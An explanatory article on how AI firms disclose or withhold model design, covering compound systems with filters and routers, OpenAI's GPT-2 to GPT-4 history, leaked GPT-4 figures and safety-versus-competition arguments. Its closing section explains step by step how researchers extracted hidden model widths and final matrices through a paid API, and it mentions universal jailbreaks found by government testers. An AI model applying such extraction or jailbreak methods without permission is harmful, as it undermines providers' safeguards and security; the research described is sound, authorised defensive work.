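# What AI firms disclose and withhold about the design of their models

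## What an AI firm can reveal about a deployed model

A large language model is a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on a great many numbers learned from data. It writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. The companies that make the leading models, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, choose how much to publish about how they built them. Until about 2022 they usually published details of a new model's size, structure and training. In March 2023 OpenAI withheld these details for GPT-4, citing competition and safety, and other firms have since kept much of their designs private.

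AI firms also have more to publish than they used to, because the network is now one part of a larger product. *Design Methodology and Performance Trade-offs Management for Distributed and Compound AI Systems* (2026) uses the term "compound AI system" for models joined to ordinary software by control logic, the code that picks a component for each input, supplies its context and combines the intermediate results. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude fit that description. A firm can therefore disclose the design of the network but withhold that of the rest of the system, or the reverse.

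### The route of a single request

Suppose a toxicology student asks a chatbot to explain how a nerve toxin works and to draw a picture of it. The route described here for that request is a composite of several firms' systems, because products differ in their parts and the order in which those parts run.

The request first passes through a safety filter. The filter is a classifier, a model that sorts text into categories, and the product can block, reroute or flag whatever it catches. Microsoft's Azure cloud service runs both the user's prompt and the model's answer through an "ensemble of classification models". Anthropic's help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* describes automated checks on every request to its Claude Fable models and lists toxicology among the subjects that can trigger them. The checks also cover files, search results and stored memory,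 so text that the student never typed can trigger them.

Software may then change the request before the main model sees it, a step called prompt rewriting. OpenAI's *Image generation*, a guide for programmers, gives an example in which a developer asks for a gray tabby cat "hugging an otter with an orange scarf". A language model expands this into a longer prompt in which the otter wears the scarf and both animals look cute and friendly, details the developer had not specified. Microsoft rewrites prompts for the image model DALL-E 3 by default, partly to steer pictures away from public figures and violence. Both firms return the rewritten prompt to the programmer, but whether the student sees it depends on the app.

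A system prompt is a set of standing instructions that the provider places before the user's messages, covering such things as tone, forbidden material and recent facts. Anthropic's *System prompts* gives one version of the core text for current models, used in some chats with web search off, and states that other chats use versions the company does not publish. In *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics*, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) asked Claude Fable 5.1 about its tool for ending abusive conversations and got back rules that are not in the published prompt. Claude's reply attributed them to extra blocks that depend on which features are switched on. A model's account of its own instructions is weak evidence on its own, but this one agrees with Anthropic's page.

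A system card is the document a developer publishes with a model about its tests, risks and safeguards. OpenAI's *GPT-5 system card* describes a fast model for most questions, a slower reasoning model for harder ones, and a router that chooses between them. The router chooses based on the type and complexity of the conversation, the need for tools, and explicit cues such as "think hard about this". Once a user has hit a usage limit, smaller versions of the two models take over.

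The chosen model then writes one answer, or several in parallel. If it writes several, a further step selects one or merges them. Google sells a mode of this kind as Deep Think. Doshi (2025), in *Gemini 3 Deep Think is now available in the Gemini app*, credits the mode's results on hard reasoning tests to exploring several hypotheses at once.

A safety filter also screens the model's answer. Microsoft's *Content filtering overview* states that the company filters both prompts and answers for all the models it sells directly on Azure, except audio models. When a filter flags something, the product can refuse or use a fallback, which hands the request to a different and usually weaker model. If Claude Fable 5.2's classifiers flagged the student's question, Claude Opus 5 would normally answer it. A flagged request for malware goes to the older Opus 4.8, and an attempt to extract the model's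 reasoning is refused. When a fallback model answers, Claude's apps show a notice and label the reply with that model's name. From outside, a fallback can look like a router, which also determines which model answers but does so based on what the question needs rather than on a safety flag.

If the explanation of the toxin lacks detail, the cause may be the main model, a line in the system prompt, a fallback, or a usage limit that brought in a smaller model. The student cannot tell which from the answer alone and depends on what the firm chooses to show.

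### Mixture of experts, ensemble, router, parallel runs

People often confuse four arrangements, all of which involve "several" of something.

A mixture of experts is one network in which some layers hold many blocks of parameters (the learned numbers) side by side. These blocks are called "experts", and a small component of the network sends each token through only a few of them. The blocks learn together, and none can answer a question alone. The name misleads people because an expert need not match any subject that a human would recognise.

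In an ensemble, several models process the same input, and a rule such as voting or averaging combines their outputs. The ensemble that Microsoft discloses is a filter that evaluates text but does not write it, so the disclosure does not show whether the main model is an ensemble.

A router sends each request to only one of several models. Parallel runs need only one model, which processes the same request several times.

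Mixtures of experts, ensembles, routers and parallel runs differ in how many separate models process a request and how many complete outputs they produce. In a mixture of experts, one model produces one output. In an ensemble, several models produce several outputs. A router sends the request to one of several models, which produces one output. In parallel runs, one model produces several outputs.

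The designs also differ in how much computation they need. Generating a token takes roughly two arithmetic operations for each parameter in use. For an answer of 1,000 tokens, a network with 1 trillion parameters would take about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations if every parameter were used for every token. If the network were a mixture of experts with 50 billion parameters active per token, it would take 10¹⁴, a twentieth as many. Running that mixture of experts eight times in parallel would take 8 × 10¹⁴, plus the computation needed to select one of the answers. If a router sent the question to a small model with 10 billion parameters, that model would take 2 × 10¹³.

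A firm can combine these four, so evidence for one is not evidence against another. According to The Decoder's *Google upgrades Gemini with Deep Think and flags early warning risks*, Gemini 2.5 uses a sparse mixture of experts, and Deep Think adds parallel thinking.

### What there is to disclose, and to whom

Design information about the network falls into five kinds. Architecture covers the types of layers, their number and width, and how they connect. The number of parameters is the usual measure of size, though a mixture of experts needs two figures, the total and the share active per token. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used in training. Data covers what the model learned from, where the firm got it and how the firm cleaned it. Training method covers the stages of training and what each one optimises for. *The 2023 Foundation Model Transparency Index*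 lists nearly the same items, plus hardware, as missing from OpenAI's report on GPT-4. A sixth kind has since become important, covering the components around the network: filters, rewriting, system prompts, routers, parallel runs and fallbacks.

Many firms publish little basic information about their models. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), in which academic researchers scored 13 developers, counts input and output types, size, components and architecture as basic model information. Amazon, Google, Midjourney, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI earned no points in that area. A firm with no points may still disclose some of this information. Google, for example, states in its model card for Gemini 2.5 that the model uses a sparse mixture of experts.

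Publication is only one form of disclosure, however. A firm can also tell its customers, a few selected evaluators, or a regulator. The European Commission's *Model Documentation Form*, part of a code of practice under the EU's AI Act, shows how finely one can grade the same fact for different readers:

| Kind of information | Firms that build on the model | National authorities | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
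| Architecture | General description, about 20 words | The same, plus about 100 words on key design choices | As for national authorities |
| Parameters | A range, such as 500 billion to 1 trillion | The same range | The count, to two significant figures |
| Training compute | Nothing | Order of magnitude | Two significant figures |
| Data | Types, provenance, curation | Also how the firm obtained and selected it, and its size to one significant figure | The same, with size to two significant figures |
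| Training method | Nothing | Main steps and the reasons for key choices | As for national authorities |

Business customers receive the information in their column of the form without asking, while the authorities receive theirs only on request and must keep it confidential. The form gives model size in ranges, the highest of which is "more than 1 trillion" parameters, so a customer of a very large model learns only that it exceeds that number. The law behind the form, the European Commission's *Annex XII*, is less detailed and lists "the architecture and number of parameters" among the things such customers must receive. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) argues that customers receive too little information. A company that builds a hiring tool on someone else's model has its own legal duties, but it has less knowledge and bargaining power than the model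 provider.

The general public gets the least information. *Global AI Governance Overview* (2025) explains that under the code, a firm may publish this documentation in part, in summary or not at all, and only a summary of the training content must be public. The form also has no line for routers, system prompts or safety filters. A separate chapter of the code covers safety and security, but the European Commission describes it as relevant only to the few providers of the most advanced models.

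A firm can also reveal information to selected evaluators, a group between customers and regulators. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) lists what a serious auditor would need beyond access to the system itself: records of computing use, incident reports, internal risk assessments, decision logs and interviews with staff. Secure channels, nondisclosure agreements and liability for breaches would protect the firm's secrets, but nondisclosure agreements also limit what anyone else learns from the audit. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside evaluators can publish because they were concerned that findings could reveal trade secrets.

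### The two reasons for secrecy

Competition is the simpler of the two reasons that firms give. Finding a design that works takes many failed experiments, and a rival who can read the design can skip them. Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, add that figures on how a firm divides its computing power can reveal its research strategy, or a new training run well before release. Smith, Chopra and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Transparency is it Anyway?*, list intellectual property and competitive advantage among the possible motives for withholding information. They also list exposure to legal trouble, for example over copyright, which a firm has less reason to publicize.

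The safety reason for withholding details consists of two claims that need separate evidence. The first is that details of a model's architecture, data, training method and compute help other people build dangerous models. This applies only to readers with enough money and hardware to use those details. The second is that details of filters and monitoring help people get around the safeguards on an existing model, which applies to anyone with an account.

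The concern that disclosure would help others build dangerous models applies to almost exactly the same details that a firm would want to hide from competitors, since a recipe that would help a reckless developer would also help a careful one. A firm that keeps its recipe secret for safety gains commercially whether or not the danger is real, so its secrecy is little evidence of its motive.

But disclosure has several uses. Researchers who want to replicate a model to check the claims about it need a nearly complete description of how it was made. Outside evaluators need less detail, but they have to know which parts of the system were running, because a low rate of harmful answers may come from the model or from a filter in front of it. To make an informed purchase, a buyer needs to know which model will answer, what the product does to a prompt before the model receives it, and when a weaker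 model may replace it. To hold a firm accountable, the public needs a dated record against which to check its later conduct. Charnock and colleagues make this argument about accountability, but concede that outsiders can hardly verify such a record without access to the systems.

Smith and colleagues surveyed 250 users of generative AI, 94 people who build with it and 56 policymakers. They asked how important 13 transparency features were and whether respondents thought each was available. In all three groups, system prompts and information on training data had some of the largest gaps between importance and perceived availability. Only 28% of users thought that current practice reflected their needs very well, compared with 53% of builders. The survey measured perceptions, and some of the gap may exist because people don't know what firms already publish; fewer than a third of users knew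 of system cards. Even so, a document does little for buyers or ordinary users who don't know it exists.

Whether a reason for secrecy holds depends on the detail in question. One such reason is that disclosure would help people get round safeguards. Charnock and colleagues distinguish alignment practices, which shape a model's general behaviour, from safeguards, which catch specific violations. Describing alignment practices will generally not expose a particular weakness, while describing a monitoring setup or a classifier might. The claim is therefore sound for the inner workings of a filter but weak for the number of parameters, since knowing whether a model has 500 billion parameters or 2 trillion would give almost no help to someone trying to word a malware request so that a filter misses it.

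A rival that knows a model's parameter count and the share of parameters active per token can estimate what an answer costs to produce. Competition therefore gives a firm some reason to withhold the parameter count, but hardly any reason to withhold a label that shows a Claude user that Opus 5 wrote the reply.

Even a sound reason for withholding information is mainly a reason not to tell everyone. Anthropic and OpenAI gave government testers in Britain and the United States access to non-public versions of their classifiers. Charnock and colleagues report that the testers found universal jailbreaks (prompting methods that defeat a safeguard across many kinds of request), and that the firms used the findings to strengthen their defences. Secrecy towards the testers would have left the safeguards weaker. Firms can also delay disclosure. Charnock and colleagues propose that firms first tell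 auditors and regulators how their internal models relate to their public ones, and tell the public a little later. Delay suits commercial secrets, many of which lose value once a product is released. It suits filters less well, because a description of a filter stays useful to an attacker for as long as the filter is running.

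## From published designs to the GPT-4 report, 2018 to March 2023

Before GPT-4, AI researchers normally published how they had built a model, and often the model itself. In *Artefacts of Intelligence*, a dissertation on how the field shares its work, Shevlane describes open sharing of software as "routine and expected". OpenAI's 2020 paper introducing GPT-3 shows how much a reader could work out from such a publication.

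### What readers could check about GPT-3

Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) reported in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* that GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters, 96 layers and a width of 12,288. The width, d, is how many numbers represent each token as it passes from layer to layer.

GPT-3 is a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, and each of its layers has two main parts. The attention part lets a token draw on the tokens before it. It uses four square tables of parameters, each d by d, which makes 4d². The feed-forward part then processes each token separately, expanding its d numbers to 4d and shrinking them back. That takes two tables of 4d² parameters each, or 8d². A layer therefore has about 12d² parameters, and 96 layers have

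12 × 96 × 12,288² ≈ 174 billion.

The table that turns tokens into numbers adds about 0.6 billion more, which brings the total within 0.3% of the published figure.

Training compute is just as easy to estimate. To the two operations per parameter that a network needs for each token, training adds about four more, because it also works backwards through the network to find out how each parameter should change. OpenAI trained GPT-3 on 300 billion tokens, so the total is

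6 × 175 billion × 300 billion ≈ 3.15 × 10²³ operations.

Readers can check this rule against the seven smaller models the paper also covers. For the model with 2.7 billion parameters, the rule gives about 56 petaflop/s-days, and the paper reports roughly 50. A petaflop/s-day is the work a machine does in one day at 10¹⁵ operations a second.

Brown and colleagues also published a table of the training data. Filtered pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, made up 60% of what GPT-3 learned from, although training covered less than half of that collection. Wikipedia made up only 3%, but the model went through it 3.4 times. The researchers also disclosed that a bug had left some test questions in the training data and that retraining would have cost too much, so readers knew to be careful with some of the scores.

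The GPT-3 paper identifies two collections of books only as "Books1" and "Books2", so a novelist could not find out whether GPT-3 was trained on her work. But the paper was detailed enough to help competitors. Its figures work out to 1.7 training tokens per parameter, and it points out that OpenAI was training much larger models on far fewer tokens than was typical. A rival could copy or reject that choice without paying for the experiments. In May 2022 Meta released OPT-175B, whose name gives the same parameter count as GPT-3's. *In the Name of Openness* (Giansiracusa, 2022) described it as an open alternative to GPT-3.

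### GPT-2: the design without the weights

OpenAI held back a model on safety grounds a year before GPT-3. *Better language models and their implications* (2019) announced GPT-2 and warned that people could use it to write misleading news, impersonate others online and mass-produce spam or abusive posts. OpenAI released only the smallest of four versions, withholding the weights (the values of the parameters) of the other three, along with the training data and training code. In its charter, written the year before, the company had predicted that "safety and security concerns will reduce our traditional publishing in the future".

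The design, however, was public from the start. Radford, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, gave the number of layers and the width of all four versions. The smallest was equivalent to OpenAI's first GPT model of 2018, and the next to the largest version of BERT, a Google model from the same year. OpenAI then released the weights in stages:

| Weights released | Parameters | Layers | Width | Credibility of its text, out of 10 |
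|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2019 | 124 million | 12 | 768 | – |
| May 2019 | 355 million | 24 | 1,024 | 6.07 |
| August 2019 | 774 million | 36 | 1,280 | 6.72 |
| November 2019 | 1.5 billion | 48 | 1,600 | 6.91 |

The credibility scores come from a survey by researchers at Cornell University. The parameter counts are the ones OpenAI gave later. Radford and colleagues had given 117 million for the smallest version, but the arithmetic used above for GPT-3 gives 124 million, so a reader could have caught the error.

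The risk of misuse was a better reason to withhold the weights than to withhold the design. A spammer can use a working model immediately, but knowing the number of layers is useless to him without the data, hardware and skill to train a network. OpenAI knew that some groups had all three. It wanted to limit how many organisations could release such a model at first and give the field time to discuss the implications.

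OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2 did gain some time. By August 2019, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, but none had published a full-size model. Hugging Face, a company that distributes AI models, and a team from the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington had also chosen to release their own models in stages. The delay therefore depended on other groups' restraint rather than on any technical obstacle.

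OpenAI's partners studied the risks in the meantime. In one group of readers, 72% judged articles by GPT-2 credible, compared with 83% for real New York Times articles, though a person had picked the better GPT-2 samples. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies showed that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda for four ideologies. OpenAI's own detector caught about 95% of text from the largest version, but the company considered that rate too low for the detector to be used on its own.

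Even so, when it published that version, OpenAI reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far". *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), the company's longer report on the experiment, gives this as one reason for releasing the two largest versions. That finding is fairly weak evidence about the danger of the full model, because the public did not have that model during the months OpenAI was watching for misuse. The company also conceded that it could not be aware of every threat.

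Releasing GPT-2 in stages made the final release easier to justify. OpenAI was more inclined to release the largest version because its text was rated only slightly more credible than that of the version already out (6.91 against 6.72). But a firm that compares each model only with the previous one can make a large change through small steps without ever deciding whether the total change is acceptable.

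Critics including François Chollet, who created the programming library Keras, called the policy a publicity stunt, according to VentureBeat. Anima Anandkumar, then a research director at the chip maker Nvidia, argued that it hurt students and academics with few resources and would hardly slow a malicious group, which could rebuild the model from the paper. The replications support her point about rebuilding the model, at least for groups with money.

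Hugh Zhang, a researcher at Stanford, argued more generally for publication in The Gradient's *OpenAI*. He distinguished destructive technologies, such as nuclear weapons, from deceptive ones, such as photo editing. Knowing about a bomb doesn't protect people from it, but knowing how easily pictures can be faked makes people harder to fool, so he thought wide publication defended better against deceptive technologies. He would still have accepted a short delay if OpenAI had committed to a release date. *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model*, a reply in the same magazine, objected that the comparison with Photoshop fails because fake media had never been so easy to make and people had never relied so much on social media for the truth.

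OpenAI's policy researchers Amanda Askell and Miles Brundage gave a more modest defence, saying they were being cautious because they were not confident that the good uses would outweigh the bad ones. Peter Eckersley of the Partnership on AI, an industry body that included OpenAI, told MIT Technology Review that the staged release had been "a useful experiment".

### Access through an interface

OpenAI kept GPT-3's weights private and sold access to the model through an API, a programming interface that let customers' software send text to OpenAI's servers and get text back. OpenAI (2020) gave three reasons: selling access would help pay for its research, the models were so large that few organisations could run them anyway, and it could respond to misuse by cutting off a customer, whereas nobody can recall published weights.

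The third reason is a stronger form of the GPT-2 argument. OpenAI reviewed each application before it went live, which it could not have done with a downloaded model. But the API also brought in revenue, so it is hard to tell from OpenAI's choice whether control or money mattered more. In September 2020, OpenAI also licensed GPT-3 to Microsoft for use in Microsoft's own products. The paper describing GPT-3's design in detail stayed public, but people could use the model only on OpenAI's terms.

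An API also lets a firm change how it handles requests without telling the customer. In July 2022 OpenAI announced a new technique for its image generator, DALL-E 2, which had tended to depict people from a narrow range of backgrounds. The technique was applied "at the system level" to prompts that described a person, such as a firefighter, without giving a race or gender. In OpenAI's tests, users were 12 times more likely to say that the images included people of diverse backgrounds with the technique than without it. "System level" suggests that the change was outside the network, but the announcement did not explain how the technique worked.

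Users inferred that hidden software was probably adding words to the end of their prompts. Richard Zhang of Adobe Research tested this by asking for a person holding a sign and ending the prompt at "that says", so that the model might paint any added words on the sign. According to a press report in the AI Incident Database, he got an image of a Black woman whose sign read "BLACK". A similar prompt for pixel art produced a woman with a sign reading "FEMALE". In NBC News' *No quick fix*, Max Woolf, another user who had tested the system, said the rumoured method added a gender or a race at random. NBC noted that OpenAI's post had not mentioned such a method.

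The results of the sign test are hard to explain unless something was adding those words. But the evidence is a handful of images that users chose to share, with no count of the signs with other text.

The usual reasons for secrecy, competition and safety, do not fit this case well. Adding a word to a prompt is too simple an idea to be worth much to a rival. A description would not have helped anyone evade a safeguard either, because users could already infer from the announcement that specifying race and gender would avoid the change. The silence did have a disadvantage for users. One complained in *DALLE*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, that altering prompts without consent undermined people who had tuned their wording to get exact results.

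### The GPT-4 report

Before the *GPT-4 Technical Report*, released on 14 March 2023, OpenAI had withheld weights, data and details of the surrounding system, but had still published the design of its language models. The 98-page report states near the beginning that it gives no further details about architecture, model size, hardware, training compute, dataset construction or training method, citing "the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models like GPT-4". OpenAI did not specify which reason applied to which item, so readers cannot tell whether it withheld the number of parameters, for instance, for safety or only to protect its competitive position.

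The design details in the GPT-4 report would fit most chatbots of the time. GPT-4 is a transformer trained on public and licensed data to predict the next token. OpenAI then adjusted it through reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards a model for the kinds of answer human raters prefer. These details are not enough to repeat the GPT-3 calculation for GPT-4. Any figure for GPT-4's size comes from later leaks and outside estimates.

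The report discloses much more about testing. It lists results for dozens of exams and benchmarks and describes checks for test questions in the training data. OpenAI found that parts of one benchmark had accidentally been included in that data, so it left the benchmark out of the results.

The GPT-4 report also explains one part of the safety training step by step. A copy of GPT-4 acted as a classifier. It received the model's answer, a written rubric and usually the prompt, and sorted the answer into a category such as a refusal in the desired style, an evasive refusal, forbidden content or a safe reply. OpenAI then rewarded the model for refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones. Elsewhere the report withholds this kind of information about training methods, so OpenAI evidently saw little risk in publishing this one, or some benefit.

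The most unusual disclosure concerns prediction. OpenAI wanted to know how good GPT-4 would be before it had finished training it. It trained smaller models in the same way with 1,000 to 10,000 times less compute and measured their loss, which is a score for how badly a model predicts the next token. It then fitted a curve to the results:

L(C) = aCᵇ + c

Here L is the loss, C is the training compute, and c is the loss that would remain no matter how much compute was added. The constants a and b describe how quickly the rest of the loss shrinks. OpenAI made its prediction shortly after GPT-4's training began, without using partial results, and the curve came very close to the final loss.

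OpenAI made a similar forecast for HumanEval, a set of short programming problems. It excluded the 15 hardest, sorted the others into six groups by difficulty and recorded its predictions before training ended. The report shows a close match for the third-easiest group and describes the predictions for the other groups as almost as accurate. The main exception was the easiest group, on which GPT-4 did worse than predicted.

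These results are impressive, but a reader can't do much with them. The report doesn't give the values of the constants a, b and c. Its charts show compute as a fraction of GPT-4's, so no run has an absolute figure. OpenAI measured the loss on its private code. Publishing this way makes sense for a firm worried about competitors, because the charts show that the method works without helping anyone else use it. The safety reason fits less well, because OpenAI wrote that predicting capabilities is important for safety and that it hoped the practice would become a common goal in the field. The constants would have made that easier for other developers.

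In the report, OpenAI also said it planned to give further technical details to "additional third parties" who could advise it on weighing competition and safety against the scientific value of openness. There is little public evidence that it did so. More than 50 outside experts had tested GPT-4 for dangers, but that was before the report appeared, and testing a model does not require knowing its design. In an interview the day after the report appeared, OpenAI's chief scientist pointed out that some academic and research institutions had access to its systems, but having access to a system is different from being given technical details about it. Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI* (2024), an assessment of what the company had disclosed about GPT-4 by May 2024, still found no public figures for dataset size, training compute or amount of hardware. Private briefings would not show up in such an assessment,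 so OpenAI may have shared the details as planned. This is almost impossible to check, because OpenAI did not name the third parties in the report or set a date.

### Competition first, safety later

The GPT-4 report gives both competition and safety as reasons for withholding details of the model's design. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, told The Verge that safety was "not yet as salient a reason as the competitive side" (Vincent, *OpenAI co-founder on company's past approach to openly sharing research*). He said that GPT-4 had taken nearly the whole company a long time to develop and that many other firms wanted to do the same. He expected the balance to change once models became powerful enough to make it easy to cause great harm.

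According to Kahn (2023), in *With GPT-4, OpenAI’s chief scientist says …*, Sutskever gave Fortune the same account: the secrecy was mainly due to competition, and limiting information for safety's sake would become important in the future. These statements are good evidence because they come from a senior insider and were unflattering to a company with a public-interest mission. They suggest that in March 2023 the safety reason was largely a forecast.

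Sutskever also said of OpenAI's earlier openness, "We were wrong," arguing that it makes no sense to open-source an extremely powerful AI. That is an argument against giving away a working model, which OpenAI had stopped doing with its leading language models in 2020. It explains withholding the number of layers only if knowing the design would bring a dangerous developer appreciably closer to a model of the same power. This may well be true of a full recipe, but it is less plausible for a single figure such as the parameter count.

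Ben Schmidt, a vice president at the data company Nomic AI, cared most about the training data. In *Calling it shut on OpenAI* (Schmidt, 2023), he argued that the choice of data builds biases into a model, and that people need to know about those biases to decide where not to use the model. He told Vincent, for example, that he would not trust a self-driving car trained without any experience of snow. OpenAI's record did not reassure him. For GPT-2, OpenAI had selected web pages by whether users of the forum Reddit had upvoted links to them, and Schmidt's company had found plenty of awful material in a public reconstruction of that dataset.

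Schmidt suspected a third motive, that a company is harder to sue if it hides its data. Artists were suing Stability AI, whose image generator had learned from a public dataset that anyone could search for their own pictures. When Vincent asked about this, Sutskever answered that "training data is technology" and that OpenAI withheld it for much the same reason it withheld the number of parameters. He did not reply when asked whether OpenAI could rule out pirated material in the data. That does not establish what the data contained, but the legal motive would explain why OpenAI was secretive about data as early as GPT-3, when it still published the architecture in full.

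William Falcon, the head of the software company Lightning AI, told VentureBeat that OpenAI had every right to stop others copying its models, but he objected to a product announcement "masquerading as research", with benchmark results that nobody could validate. He was partly wrong about the results, since anyone with access to GPT-4 could rerun the public benchmarks, and OpenAI released software for doing so. But outsiders could not check whether the questions had been in the training data, which made high scores hard to interpret. In Vice's *OpenAI’s GPT-4 Is Closed Source and Shrouded in Secrecy*, Sasha Luccioni, a researcher at Hugging Face, said that as a scientist she found it hard to rely on results she could not verify or replicate.

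Falcon also feared that OpenAI would set a bad precedent for start-ups without a background in academic research, and asked how outside researchers could suggest fixes for a model they knew nothing about. Yet his account of the industry supports OpenAI's commercial reasoning. He said that companies such as Anthropic had replicated many of OpenAI's results because they knew the methods, and that each new product was taking less time to copy. In the same week, as Stanford HAI's *AI Spring?* (2023) recounts, Stanford researchers published a method for building Alpaca, a small model based on Meta's LLaMA, that greatly reduced the cost of matching the approximate abilities of GPT-3.5, OpenAI's previous generation of models.

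Most of the early reactions were negative, but the secrecy had some support. Jess Whittlestone, head of AI policy at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, told Vincent that OpenAI had good reasons for not sharing more. She was worried that AI was advancing faster than society could adapt, and slowing the spread of the methods would buy some time. LLaMA's weights had leaked online only weeks before, and a developer may not be able to take back what it has shared. But Whittlestone also saw a danger in concentrating power, and did not think individual companies should make these decisions. She wanted agreed rules and independent third parties to scrutinise the risks. Mark Riedl of Georgia Tech doubted that secrecy protected anyone. In a tweet that Vice quoted, he wrote that OpenAI was doing nothing that others with the resources could not do, and was "just protecting their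 place in the market". If he was right, secrecy would at most delay well-funded developers, though Whittlestone's argument depends on roughly that kind of delay.

### Google's change between PaLM and PaLM 2

Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, told Vice that research on large models seemed to be entering a "proprietary" phase, with other companies following OpenAI. Falcon, however, contrasted Google with OpenAI, saying Google kept some models private but always wrote papers that others could replicate, at least in principle.

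In its April 2022 paper on the language model PaLM, Google disclosed that the model had 540 billion parameters, 118 layers and a width of 18,432, and was trained on 780 billion tokens. Applying the rule used for GPT-3 to these figures gives about 2.5 × 10²⁴ operations, eight times GPT-3's training compute.

In May 2023, two months after the GPT-4 report, Google published its report on PaLM 2 without the parameter counts or detailed architecture of the final models. The timing fits Kambhampati's prediction but does not show that Google was copying OpenAI, since both firms faced the same competition. Google did disclose that the largest PaLM 2 model was significantly smaller than PaLM and took more compute to train. If the same rule holds for PaLM 2, that model must have trained on more text than PaLM's 780 billion tokens, but readers could not work out how much more from those two statements.

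## Design details leaked or inferred by outsiders, 2023 to 2026

OpenAI left GPT-4's size out of its report of 14 March 2023. Ten days later the news site Semafor, which had spoken to eight people familiar with the company's inside story, reported that the model had 1 trillion parameters. The reference page *GPT-4* reproduces the passage. More detailed claims followed that summer.

### The claims about GPT-4's experts

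On 20 June 2023 George Hotz, who founded the self-driving company Comma.ai, claimed that GPT-4 was a mixture of eight parts with 220 billion parameters each. According to The Algorithmic Bridge's *GPT-4’s Secret Has Been Revealed*, Soumith Chintala of Meta, a co-founder of the programming library PyTorch, repeated the claim the same day. The Latent Space podcast hosts, who had interviewed Hotz, asked listeners in their notes to *Commoditizing the Petaflop* not to obsess over the GPT-4 discussion because it was "mostly rumor".

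On 10 July SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers the chip industry, published a fuller description of GPT-4. According to The Decoder's summary, the model had about 1.8 trillion parameters in 120 layers, with 16 experts of about 111 billion parameters each. Two experts processed each token, and OpenAI had trained the model on about 13 trillion tokens.

Hotz's figures multiply to 1.76 trillion parameters and SemiAnalysis's to 1.78 trillion, a difference of about 1%. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because SemiAnalysis published three weeks after Hotz spoke and both may have drawn on the same insiders. The two counts may describe the same design, because two of SemiAnalysis's experts together have 222 billion parameters, almost exactly Hotz's figure for a single part. Semafor's figure of 1 trillion is harder to reconcile with either total.

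OpenAI confirmed none of this at the time. Its own report establishes only that GPT-4 is a transformer. If SemiAnalysis was right, though, readers could finally repeat the calculation that the GPT-3 paper had allowed:

6 × 222 billion × 13 trillion ≈ 1.7 × 10²⁵ operations

That counts only the experts and comes to about 55 times GPT-3's training compute.

Some people took the claims to mean that GPT-4 was an ensemble. "Eight times 220 billion" sounds like eight complete models, and The Algorithmic Bridge called GPT-4 a mixture of smaller models. Matt Rickard, a software blogger, described such a design as a "sparsely activated ensemble". The phrase is partly apt, because the network adds up the outputs of the experts it picks for each token, much as an ensemble averages the outputs of its models. But an expert cannot write an answer alone, as a model in an ensemble can. An ensemble of eight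 220-billion-parameter models would also use all 1.76 trillion parameters for every token, while the design that SemiAnalysis described would use about an eighth of its expert parameters.

### Measuring a model's width through its API

In March 2024 two groups of researchers showed that a paying customer could measure one design detail, a model's width, without relying on a leak. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) recovered the exact width of several OpenAI models. Most of the team worked at Google DeepMind, and one member worked at OpenAI.

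The method relies on the last step of a language model's computation. After processing the text so far, the network holds a list of h numbers, where h is the model's width. It multiplies this list by a fixed matrix, a table with one row per vocabulary token, to get a score for every possible next token. GPT-4's vocabulary has about 100,000 tokens, while the width of a large model is usually several thousand. Producing so many scores from a much shorter list leaves a pattern in the scores.

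Suppose a toy model has a width of 2 and a vocabulary of five words. The first column of numbers below is the matrix. For three prompts, the network produces the pairs (1, 2), (3, 1) and (5, 0). A word's score for each prompt is its first matrix entry times the pair's first number, plus its second entry times the pair's second number.

| Word | Matrix row | Scores, prompt A | Scores, prompt B | Scores, prompt C |
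|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat | 1, 0 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| dog | 0, 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| fish | 1, 1 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| bird | 2, −1 | 0 | 5 | 10 |
| tree | 3, 1 | 5 | 10 | 15 |

An outsider who sees only the scores can notice that column C equals twice column B minus column A. Columns A and B are not multiples of each other, but any further prompt will give a column that is a combination of the two. The rank, which is the smallest number of columns needed to build all the others, is therefore 2, the same as the model's width.

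In a real model, too, once an outsider has collected more than h lists of scores, new lists add no independent information. The rank gives only a minimum for the width, but the two are equal if the prompts are varied enough and the matrix has no redundant columns. Rounding errors obscure the rank, so the researchers looked for a sharp drop in the singular values, which measure how much each independent direction contributes to the scores. They tested this on six open models, and for five their estimate was within one of the true width. For the smallest GPT-2 they got 757 instead of 768, because the trained model effectively uses only 757 dimensions.

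OpenAI's API returned only a few scores at a time, but Carlini and colleagues found a way to reconstruct the rest. With OpenAI's permission, they tried the method on five of its models, and OpenAI confirmed that every width was correct:

| Model | Width | Cost of finding the width |
|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | withheld | $200 |
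| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | withheld | $800 |

The researchers also recovered the whole final matrix of ada for $4 and of babbage for $12, up to a transformation that leaves the model's outputs unchanged. They estimated that extracting the matrix of gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct would cost about $2,000, but did not do it, to keep the weights secure. They deleted the data they had collected.

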